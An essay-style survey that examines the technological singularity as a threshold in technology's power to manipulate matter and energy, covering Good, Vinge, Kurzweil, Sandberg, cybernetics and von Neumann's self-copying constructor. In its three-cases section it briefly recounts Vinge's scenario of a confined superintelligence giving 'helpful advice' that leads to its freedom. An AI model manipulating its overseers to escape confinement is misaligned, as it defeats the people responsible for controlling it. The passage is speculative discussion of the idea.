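# The Technological Singularity as a Threshold in the Power to Manipulate Matter and Energy

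## The definition, its origins and the other meanings of singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology changes human life so deeply that the past is no longer a guide. Most writers define it by the speed of technological change, or by the arrival of machines more intelligent than any person. A less common definition, which can be called the "capability definition", depends on what technology can do, regardless of how fast it changes. It places the singularity at the point where technology can manipulate matter and energy intelligently. People who expect that point to arrive usually argue from exponential improvement, which is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time and so has a constant doubling time.

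### The capability definition in four parts

The word "point" makes the singularity a threshold, a level of ability that technology either has or has not reached. A civilisation that took millennia to develop the required ability would reach the singularity just as surely as one that took a decade, so exponential improvement is not part of the definition. It belongs to a forecast about how and when the technology will arrive, and someone could accept the definition while thinking the forecast is wrong.

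The definition requires technology to do the manipulating, so people with poor tools would not satisfy it, however much physics they knew. The role of human operators is less clear. A surgical robot moves tissue only while a surgeon works the controls, and the definition doesn't settle whether the robot manipulates the tissue or the robot and surgeon do so together.

The definition requires technology to manipulate matter and energy, which includes atoms, materials, living tissue, fuel and sunlight. Producing a proof or a program is not enough. Any computer would meet this condition if it were read very literally, because all computers move electrons. The definition is therefore meaningful only if it refers to a wide range of physical things, beyond the inside of a chip.

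Manipulating matter and energy "intelligently" means steering them towards a chosen result. A landslide moves a great deal of matter and a bomb releases a great deal of energy, but neither does this. The word has weaker and stronger senses, and a thermostat satisfies the weakest.

No standard text on the singularity contains this definition, and its wording seems to have no identifiable author. In *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, Danaylov (2012) gathered sixteen definitions and anticipations of the idea, the earliest from 1847, and invited readers to supply the seventeenth. The capability definition is not among them. The nearest comes from the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who in 1993 imagined intelligent machines working on an ever smaller scale "until coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought". Moravec imagined all the matter ending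 up as thought, whereas the capability definition does not limit what the matter is used for.

### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a sensible value. The usual example is y = 1/x. When x is 0.1, y is 10, and when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. As x shrinks toward zero, y grows without limit, and at zero the division is undefined. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the word, uses this example to explain it in the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, available as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005).

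Physicists adopted the word for black holes. After a massive star explodes, its remnant can collapse until the equations give zero volume and infinite density at its centre. This centre is the singularity. The event horizon is a boundary of finite size around it. Not even light can escape from inside this boundary, so nobody outside can observe what happens there.

The mathematical sense compares the future to a quantity that grows past every limit, while the black hole sense compares it to a region that nobody can see into. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) applies the mathematical sense to Kurzweil, with the rate of progress as the function. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, instead traces the technological term to black holes and takes it to mean that people living before the event cannot foresee what comes after it.

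Few people defend the idea that the technological singularity involves a literal infinity. An exponential curve is finite at every date, and Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, states that exponential growth does not imply infinity. Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical shift at their present level of intelligence. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that the mathematical association has led people to assume that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

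Neither comparison suits the capability definition very well, because an ability to rearrange matter involves no infinite quantity, and people could in principle describe it in detail long before anyone had it. That leaves the everyday English sense of a unique event with unusual consequences.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The technological use of the word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

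This is Ulam's own summary, written without quotation marks, and he did not record which of the two men had used the word "singularity". But the Kurzweil Library's chapter presents the sentence as a quotation from von Neumann, as does *What is the Singularity?*, a page from Transpolitica, a group that writes about technology and politics. The sentence concerns acceleration and a break in human affairs, not machine intelligence or control over matter. Ulam also describes a project much closer to the capability definition. At the end of his life, von Neumann was working on a mathematical theory of automata and organisms, but because of his illness he had barely begun it.

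The second source of the idea is a paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who never used the word singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones again, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Kurzweil's 2005 chapter and Danaylov's list both quote the passage without that condition.

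Good argued that more intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones, but he included no separate step for building them. Turning each design into a working machine requires factories, materials and power, and the capability definition is about this step. Elsewhere in the paper, Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that ultraintelligent designers would create all later machines. He also thought it more probable than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century.

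Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, put the word and the idea together in an opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, records the piece as his first attempt in print. In it, as quoted by Danaylov, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the resulting transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He also complained that a novelist could no longer write a believable story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

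Ten years later, Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that most of the literature cites. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large network that does so together with its users, an interface so close that a person and a computer count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human brain.

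In the same essay, Vinge came close to considering the capability definition but rejected it, because he did not think technical power alone would amount to a singularity. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas Vinge wrote that for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought this might happen if nobody could automate the design work that better hardware demands. Performance would then level off in the early 2000s. People would own very powerful machines, none of which ever woke up, and would probably look back on the period as a golden age and the end of progress.

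### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil's work comes closest to the capability definition, but the Kurzweil Library's chapter defines the singularity by pace, as a coming period of technological change so fast, and so deep in its effects, that human life will never be the same. This definition is based on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that each stage of technology speeds up the next, so that progress is exponential or faster.

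The physical part of Kurzweil's account belongs to a history of the universe in six epochs. Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before it to create something new. In the first, physics and chemistry, atoms hold information in their structure. The second is biology, which stores information in DNA, and the third is brains, which store it in patterns of neurons. The fourth, the current epoch, is technology, which stores information in the designs of hardware and software. The fifth is the merger of human technology with human intelligence. In the sixth, which he calls "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter and energy it meets.

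Kurzweil calls that last process saturation, which he defines as using matter and energy for computation to an optimal degree. Saturation resembles the capability definition, since it involves intelligence working on matter and energy on the largest possible scale. But in the 2005 chapter, the singularity begins in the fifth epoch and saturation comes in its aftermath. The two ideas also differ because saturation is a state that matter is in, whereas a capability is something technology could do, even if it is never used that way. In addition, matter in a saturated universe is used only for computation. The 2024 book keeps this picture and calls the converted matter "computronium".

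Kurzweil also places something like the capability threshold early in his timetable. In the 2005 chapter in the Kurzweil Library, he predicted that in the 2020s, manufacturing devices based on nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, would be able to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. This fits the capability definition better than saturation does, because it describes a broad ability to make things and leaves open what people make. Yet he treats it as one development on the way to the singularity, which he expects about two decades later. In the sequel, nanotechnology is still maturing in the 2030s.

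His dates have otherwise stayed the same. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine communicating by text must be indistinguishable from a person, and he repeated the prediction in 2005 and 2024. He places the singularity around 2045. Kurzweil now describes it less as a rate of change and more as an event, in which nanotechnology connects human brains to layers of virtual neurons in remote computers and multiplies their computing power millions of times. In the 2005 book the singularity begins with the fifth epoch, but in the 2024 book the fifth epoch arrives with the Turing test in 2029, sixteen years before the singularity. The two accounts can be reconciled by treating the singularity as a long period that peaks in 2045, but it would then not be a threshold, because a threshold has to be a point.

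Popular accounts also place mastery of matter after the singularity. Explaining the Future's *The Singularity*, a page on a futurist's website, describes a moment beyond which "almost anything will be technologically possible", with control over all forms of life and of inorganic matter. This wording is very close to the capability definition, but the page describes the singularity itself as an event horizon that exponential progress is bringing nearer.

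### Nine meanings and three features

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sorted the uses of the term into nine types and gave each a letter:

- A, accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it.
- B, self-improving technology: better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology.
- C, intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves and so become smarter again.
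- D, emergence of superintelligence.
- E, prediction horizon: rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge.
- F, phase transition: society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which artificial minds succeed humanity.
- G, complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis changes the rules.
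- H, inflexion point: growth follows a logistic curve, which starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling, and the singularity is the moment when acceleration turns into deceleration.
- I, infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time.

Sandberg lists Kurzweil under type A, Good under type C and Vinge under type E, and says that few people, if any, find type I plausible. He also notes that many writers, including Vinge, mix the types freely, and that some critics would rather drop the word.

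None of the definitions in the list mentions control over matter. Type D does set a threshold, but it is a level of intelligence. Type H is, in Sandberg's description, a historically brief passage from a pre-technological state to a "maximally advanced" one, rather than the arrival at that advanced state. In his equation for knowledge X with a ceiling K, the growth rate r(K − X)X is largest when X is half of K, so a civilisation at its inflexion point would still have half of what is knowable left to learn.

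One of Sandberg's models, linear takeover, already describes a singularity without acceleration. Human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. Machines reach the human level at t = (X − a)/b without any acceleration, although observers may perceive a sudden jump because they notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it. The same model describes the capability threshold if physical ability replaces machine intelligence and the level required by the capability definition replaces the human level.

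Amnon Eden, who directs a London think tank called the Sapience Project, looked instead for what the definitions share. He concluded that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century has three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration can be in almost any quantity, from computations per dollar to economic output. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, which may take hours or decades. Eden and his co-authors left superintelligence out of the definition they published in 2013 because they took it as implied. By Eden's account, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank the coming step above earlier leaps in complexity.

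The capability definition requires none of Eden's three features, so a critic could fairly argue that it should have another name. One candidate is "technological maturity", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a condition in which productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. This is closer to the capability definition than any of Sandberg's nine types, but Bostrom does not offer it as a meaning of singularity. Danaylov lists him under superintelligence.

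Maturity and capability are still not quite the same. Maturity is relative to the ceiling set by the laws of physics, while the capability threshold is a fixed level of ability that might lie far below that ceiling. If those laws turned out to allow very little beyond what engineers already do, civilisation would be nearly mature today but unable to rearrange most kinds of matter at will. A technology that could build almost anything to order but wasted nearly all its energy would have passed the threshold while remaining far from maturity.

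### Three cases that pull the definitions apart

Writers treat these ideas as one partly because they expect the events to happen together. Sandberg observes that the elements are likely to occur in parallel but need not. Imagining cases where they occur separately is a good way to see what each definition implies.

Suppose that a computer surpasses every human mind in every field but has no tools. It cannot run a laboratory or a factory, nobody builds what it designs, and life outside goes on at its usual pace. By Vinge's standard the singularity has happened, because a superhuman intelligence exists. Good's ultraintelligent machine exists too, though his intelligence explosion could go only as far as the machine could get by rewriting its own program. By the capability definition, the singularity has not happened yet. Vinge would have doubted that the situation could last. He asks the reader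 to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly, and supposes that the prisoner would sooner or later offer "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He may well be right, but his argument is about how soon the machine would get tools, and having intelligence would still be different from having tools.

Suppose a civilisation adds the same modest amount to its physical skills every century. After ten thousand years it can make nearly any object that physics permits, grow any organ and store energy in any form it likes. Machines do the work and adjust it as they go, but none is more intelligent than a person. This civilisation has crossed the capability threshold and is close to technological maturity. Yet no generation saw change speed up, and each could foresee roughly what its grandchildren would live with, so Kurzweil's period of explosive change never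 came. The civilisation does have Vinge's glut of technical riches, though it may have absorbed them better than he feared.

In the third case, software progresses very fast and nothing else does. Programs become many times better each year at mathematics, translation and writing further programs, while chemistry, construction and power generation stay as they are. Anyone who defines the singularity by accelerating change could reasonably call this a singularity, as long as society changes with the software. For Vinge and Good, it depends on whether the programs come to outthink people, which the case leaves open. Under the capability definition, it is not a singularity, because the programs move electrons through existing chips and have gained no new power over anything else.

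The table gives the verdict on each case under the main definitions. Technological maturity is there for comparison.

| Definition | Superintelligence without tools | Ten thousand steady years | Fast progress in software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability definition | No | Yes | No |
| Technological maturity | No | Yes | No |
| Accelerating change | No | No | Yes, if society changes with it |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Yes | No | Only if the software outthinks people |
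| Intelligence explosion | Only if reprogramming is enough for repeated self-improvement | No | Only if the software keeps raising its own intelligence |
| Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together | No | No | Only if the software outthinks people and history takes a sharp turn |

The middle column matters most because its entry is yes for the capability definition and no for every established meaning of singularity in the table. Evidence for one kind of singularity therefore may not be evidence for another. For example, a steep fall in the price of computation directly supports a claim about acceleration, but it supports a claim about command of matter only with a further argument connecting cheaper computation to better chemistry, better factories and more energy.

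The slow civilisation is also a problem for the capability definition. Its skills grow by small steps, from stone to steel to semiconductors to living cells, and a historian would struggle to name the century in which its technology first became able to manipulate matter and energy intelligently. If a civilisation made the same progress in ten years, the possible dates would span only a decade, which makes the problem harder to notice, but the definition would be just as vague. Turning it into a testable threshold requires specifying how wide a range of matter technology must control, how precisely it must control it, and how many of the decisions machines must make themselves.

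## What it means to manipulate matter and energy intelligently

Early humans were using tools to manipulate matter and energy before *Homo sapiens* existed. Chipping a flint into a blade steers matter towards a chosen result, and keeping a fire going overnight does the same with energy. The chart of milestones in the Kurzweil Library chapter includes both the first stone tools and the domestication of fire. If either counts as intelligent manipulation, technology crossed the capability threshold hundreds of thousands of years ago and there is nothing left to forecast. The capability definition is therefore useful only if, in some sense, technology cannot yet manipulate matter and energy intelligently.

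### Four readings

The phrase has at least four readings. In ascending order of strength, they can go by the names directed, narrow, general and saturation.

On the directed reading, people supply the intelligence, and technology adds force, reach or precision. A person chooses the result, watches the material and corrects the tool. Any tool that changes some material or releases some energy as its user intended, even a hand axe, is enough to confirm this reading.

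On the narrow reading, technology senses the state of some material, uses a model to predict the effects of different actions, chooses one and carries it out, all within a single task. The test is to remove the operator and disturb the process. The narrow reading is true if the machine still reaches the chosen result in circumstances for which nobody gave it specific instructions. A weak form, with sensing and acting but no model, dates from antiquity. The Greek engineer Ktesibios needed water to run into his clock at a steady rate, but water flows faster from a full vessel than from a half-empty one. *The Things We Do* explains that he kept the water in the vessel at a constant level by much the same method as a modern flush toilet, in which a float sinks with the water, opens a valve and closes it again once the water has risen.

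On the general reading, technology does all this across nearly any physical task, including tasks its builders never thought of. People may still say what they want, but they don't work out the steps. Kurzweil's forecast of devices that can make almost any physical product covers only part of this, because physical work also includes surgery, repair and farming. Explaining the Future suggests that such control might, for example, let people turn any kind of waste into food.

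Testing the general reading would take a large set of physical tasks, chosen by people who had no part in building the system and including some they devised after it was finished. The system would have to complete nearly all of them without being redesigned or helped by engineers. Even fifty tasks would be informative if they were drawn at random, because a system that can do 90 per cent of all physical tasks would complete all fifty only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰). However, nobody has a list of all physical tasks to draw from.

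On the saturation reading, matter and energy become intelligent processes, as in Kurzweil's sixth epoch. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into increasingly efficient computers, and the process stops at computronium, the best possible computer per unit of matter. In an outward explosion, more and more matter turns into computers of fixed efficiency, and the process stops when no convertible matter remains within reach. Saturation would be complete when both processes had stopped.

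An outside observer could see the matter changing but might not be able to confirm that the result was intelligent. Software minds would have good reasons to compress their information, and maximally compressed information looks the same as random noise. Hutter thinks that outsiders could still measure some coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties, but doubts that they would connect them with intelligence. The saturation reading could therefore come true without humans being able to verify it.

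### Six hard cases

A household thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off. It has no model of the house and no alternatives to compare, so it satisfies only the weak form of the narrow reading, as Ktesibios's clock did. In *Teleology*, Tugby (2024) suggests that thermostats are arguably goal-directed. But he adds that the water cycle might well be too, so having a goal in this sense falls far short of intelligence.

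A ribosome is a molecular machine that builds proteins in living cells. It reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time and joins the matching amino acid to a growing chain. Few factories come close to its precision, and it can make an enormous variety of proteins. However, the gene, not the ribosome, determines the sequence. Ribosomes also evolved without an engineer, so a natural one isn't technology. When biotechnologists put the human insulin gene into bacteria, they use the bacteria's ribosomes as tools, which fits the reading of "intelligently" as "directed by an intelligent agent."

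An oil refinery under automatic control is a much better example of the narrow reading. Its software measures temperatures, pressures and flows, predicts how they would respond to different valve settings, and picks the best sequence of changes. It makes the first change, measures again and recalculates. Operators mostly set targets and deal with emergencies. The software senses, models, chooses and acts, but it would be useless for building a bridge.

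A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines must align each layer of a chip with the layer below to within a few nanometres, and they continually correct the silicon's position as they work. This also satisfies the narrow reading. However, engineers choose the pattern, and the machine's precision does not enable it to do anything else.

In a laboratory run by software, a program proposes a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, instruments measure the product, and the program uses the result to choose the next recipe. This is closer to the general reading than the refinery is, because the program picks experiments that nobody specified and improves its model as it goes. But it can choose only recipes its equipment can handle, and it probably couldn't replace its own broken pump.

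A hypothetical factory that copies itself would dig up raw materials, make all its parts and assemble a second factory. If it followed a fixed script, it could make only that one product, so it would fail the test for the general reading even if its copies covered a continent. Bacteria also copy themselves, and nobody credits them with general command of matter.

The cases are hard to rank because they differ in five properties that can vary independently:

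| Case | Precision | Range of tasks | Autonomy | Scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About a degree | One | Complete, within its one task | A building | Very low |
| Ribosome | Single molecules | Proteins only, but very many of them | None over what it makes | Tiny alone, large in vast numbers | Low |
| Refinery | Bulk mixtures | A few products | High between changes of target | Very large | Low per tonne |
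| Lithography machine | Nanometres | Patterns on flat silicon | High in positioning, none in design | Small | Very high |
| Software-run laboratory | Varies with its instruments | Many recipes in one field | Chooses its own experiments | Small samples | High per sample |
| Self-copying factory | Enough to make its own parts | Possibly one | High | Grows with each copy | Could fall with each copy |

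The general reading depends mainly on having both range and autonomy. Industry as a whole already has great range, making everything from aspirin to aircraft, but people design and connect the processes and step in when something unexpected happens. Refineries have plenty of autonomy but very little range. The general reading could therefore come true without any new kind of factory, if something other than people coordinated the existing ones. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) proposes seeing AI as the autonomous coordination of computerized processes across the whole industrial base, provided that each field has a suitable way for computers to control it, such as molecular computing for nanotechnology.

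Cost and scale affect the consequences of crossing the threshold more than they affect whether it has been crossed. A machine that could make any object for a billion dollars apiece would have the required ability, but few people would notice any difference in their lives.

### Purpose and feedback

The definition also depends on what "intelligently" means. One account equates it with purpose, and purpose with a kind of control. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) set out this view and helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where a plane would be when a shell arrived.

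Rosenblueth and colleagues count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and purposeful if people can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A clock is orderly but doesn't move towards a final condition, so it isn't purposeful. A gun isn't either, because someone can fire it at random. But a torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own. It works by negative feedback, which means that its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next.

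A simple model shows how this can work or fail. Suppose a heater is set to temperature g, the room is at x, and at each step the heater changes the temperature by k(g − x). Each step multiplies the error by (1 − k). If k is 0.5, the error halves every time. If k is 2.5, each correction overshoots and leaves an error 1.5 times as large in the opposite direction, so a room that starts 2 degrees too cold becomes 3 degrees too hot and then 4.5 degrees too cold. The 1943 paper describes this kind of growing oscillation in a machine that follows a moving light, and compares it to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water.

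The paper also ranks purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, which takes one prediction, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. This ranking matches the difference between a thermostat, which only reacts, and a refinery's software, which predicts. However, it leaves out the range of things a system can do, since a torpedo could predict superbly and still only be able to hit ships.

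Critics have mostly objected that the account is too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a perfectly still object surrounded by moving ones would count as behaving. Later versions of the theory identify a goal by two signs: the system can reach it from many starting points, and returns to it after a disturbance. The kidneys and muscles that hold the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent show both signs. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau makes the more serious objection that a marble in a bowl also shows both, since it rolls back to the bottom from wherever someone pushes it.

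The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the marble by adding conditions, but Bedau finds counterexamples to each. If at least two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because air temperature changes the band's length. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath qualifies. Nagel later required the balance between disturbance and correction to come from the system's own structure. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate a steam engine's speed only while connected to it. But the marble's return also depends on structure, because the marble won't return if someone shatters the bowl. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive account of goals can work, because goals involve value.

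Bedau rejects the general theory that a thing's goal, such as a machine's, is whatever people want from it. Undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. The first objection matters less for technology, which people build for their own purposes, but the marble example still holds, so feedback is at most one ingredient of intelligent manipulation.

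### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account, introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971), starts from prediction instead of mechanism. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to its material. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as designed. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, but predicting what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance really does have beliefs.

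Applied to the capability definition, this would mean that technology manipulates matter intelligently when the easiest way to predict what happens to the matter is to look at the technology's goal. A refinery fits fairly well, because someone who knows the target for the petrol can predict roughly what will come out without following every valve.

However, the strategy works on almost anything. Dennett applies it to clams, thermostats and apple trees, and quotes an electrician who told him that lightning always "wants" the best route to the ground. In an earlier passage, which Stich (2011) quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Dennett wrote that the success of the stance is a pragmatic matter, which people can settle without asking whether the object really has beliefs. This is less of a problem here than for a theory of belief, because the capability definition concerns what happens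 to matter and does not require machines to have real beliefs.

New situations are a bigger problem, because the general reading is largely about unfamiliar situations, and a good record of prediction on old tasks cannot establish it. One objection in the discussion under *Grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that explaining why a system behaves as it does requires something more, such as details of its mechanism. The reply is that people could demand an intentional description that also holds in unfamiliar situations, but that building one requires further assumptions about how the system thinks.

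### Success across many environments

Range is central to the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's account of intelligence. The review *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that they examined more than 70 definitions before proposing their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their short paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* stresses that the range must include possibilities nobody can fully anticipate. Their definition is very close to the general reading, but it refers to environments instead of physical tasks.

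The full version, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), turns the definition into a number. An agent π gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the agent's expected success in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the sum can also run over a smaller set of environments. Restricting it to physical tasks would give a rough measure of the ability in the capability definition, and would stop a program from scoring well on mathematics and games alone.

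The weights are the most disputed part, and come from Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights suit physical technology especially badly. Growing a heart valve takes a much longer description than keeping a ball in the centre of a tray, so it would add almost nothing to the score, although it is the kind of task people mean by command of matter. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), which finds the whole definition conceptually problematic, cites a rival version from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that stresses complex goals in complex environments. Weighting tasks by their usefulness to people would be another option, but it would bring in value judgements, as Bedau would expect.

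Researchers also disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should include limits on resources. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Universal Intelligence* calls the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong", on the grounds that all that matters is performing well in a wide range of environments. By that standard, AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no real computer could run in full, gets the highest possible score. The case for including resource limits is stronger in the physical world, where any measure of ability needs limits on time, energy and matter. A machine that made a drug by trying every arrangement of atoms until one worked would succeed eventually, but it could use up a planet's worth of material first.

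### Whether a vague threshold is still a threshold

Ability usually improves by degrees, so the definition faces an ancient puzzle about heaps. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one more grain never seems to make a heap. Repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that even a million grains aren't a heap. Similarly, a system that can do one physical task isn't general, and learning one more task never seems to make a system general. It appears to follow that either no system could cross the threshold or any line is arbitrary.

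The usual reply is that a vague boundary can still separate clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap, but a sand dune is clearly a heap and a single grain clearly isn't. Likewise, a refinery clearly fails the test for the general reading. A system that could do everything modern industry does, and then take on new tasks of the same difficulty given only a statement of the goal, would clearly pass. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly admitted that their own definition was relatively vague, but kept the concept of purpose because it was useful.

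This reply saves the distinction, but it turns the "point" in the definition into a band. How long technology takes to cross the band depends on the speed of progress. Suppose reasonable people would draw the line anywhere between some level of ability and eight times that level. An eightfold increase is three doublings. If ability doubles every two years, the band lasts six years, which is short enough to call a point in history. If ability doubles every twenty years, the band lasts sixty, which is probably too long.

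The problem is worse here than it is for heaps, because these systems differ in five properties and heaps differ only in their number of grains. A system with high precision and little autonomy ranks neither above nor below one with little precision and high autonomy. The best solution is to set a minimum for each property. Under the general reading, a system needs enough precision for the task at hand, a range that covers nearly all physical work, and enough autonomy that people only have to state the goal, all within a reasonable budget.

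The line may also not be arbitrary. Erden compares the singularity to a phase transition, such as water boiling, where a gradual rise in one quantity leads to an abrupt change in another. Physical technology might undergo a similar change once machines can repair, replace and extend themselves without human help, because the supply of skilled people would no longer limit progress. Whether such a threshold exists depends on how machines improve, so a definition cannot settle it.

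The argument from exponential improvement depends on the general reading, in which technology can do nearly any physical task. The directed and narrow readings are already true, so they cannot become true through further improvement. Saturation would require more than improvement, because a civilisation able to turn its surroundings into computers might choose not to. The general reading is still false, but people could test it, and a great deal would change if it became true. In particular, technology could then build the machines it designs, which is the step Good left out of the intelligence explosion.

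## Whether machines could build almost anything physics allows

To do nearly any physical task, a technology would need to make nearly any tool, including replacements for its own parts. Von Neumann gave the first exact account of such a machine in his theory of automata, which was unfinished when he died in 1957. The theory centres on the universal constructor, which can build any object in a very wide class from a description of it.

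### Von Neumann's universal constructor

Von Neumann started from a puzzle about reproduction. A factory is usually more complicated than its products, so machines that build machines ought to get simpler with every generation, yet organisms don't. In the late 1940s he found a design that avoids the decline. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list its four parts:

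- A, the constructor, builds whatever machine a description specifies.
- B, the copier, duplicates descriptions.
- C, the controller, switches the constructor and the copier on and off in the right order.
- f(A + B + C), the description, is a set of blueprints for the constructor, copier and controller.

The machine stands in a stockroom full of parts. The controller starts the copier, which copies the description, and then starts the constructor, which reads the original description, assembles a new constructor, copier and controller, and attaches the copy to them. The result is two complete machines, each consisting of (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C). The order isn't essential. In von Neumann's original model, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, the machine builds first and copies afterwards.

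The machine uses the description twice. The constructor interprets it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it symbol by symbol without interpreting it. If the constructor had to build everything in the finished machine from the description, the description would have to include a description of itself, then a description of that description, and so on without end. Because the copier duplicates the description, it only has to cover A, B and C.

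Living cells work in much the same way. Ribosomes are roughly the constructor, enzymes called DNA polymerases are the copier, the molecules that turn genes on and off are the controller, and DNA is the description. Von Neumann worked out the logic before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

If someone adds blueprints for another object, D, the machine produces a D along with each copy of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, calls this kind of general manufacturer a "maker-replicator". According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann considered copying alone trivial, since crystals do it without growing more complex. He wanted to find the minimum complexity that lets machines evolve. In his design, a change to the blueprints for D carries over to every later copy and leaves the copying machinery intact.

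"Universal" here means only that the constructor can build any finite machine made of certain kinds of parts, given an unlimited supply of those parts. Freitas and Merkle quote the researcher Barry McMullin's warning that it is not trivial to ensure that a universal constructor can build a copy of itself. McMullin also points out that self-replication requires much less than universality.

Von Neumann worked out the details only for a cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which each square changes state according to the states of its neighbours. His constructor builds "quiescent" patterns, which stay inactive until something switches them on. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, described the first full implementation, which used a slightly modified grid. The machine's body takes up 6,329 squares and its description another 145,315, and it needs about 63 billion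 steps to copy itself. Nothing in the grid wears out, overheats or runs short of material, so the design proves that a self-copying machine is logically possible but leaves open whether anyone could build one from atoms. Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026), in *Tests of constructor theory*, likewise object that the abstraction cut the model off from real physics.

### Constructor theory

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, has tried to reconnect the idea with physics. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) defines a constructor as anything that can cause a transformation in physical systems without any net change in its ability to do so again. Catalysts qualify, and factories come close. A machine that stops when its battery runs down is not a constructor, but the machine without its battery could be one for a task that includes a charged battery as an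 input.

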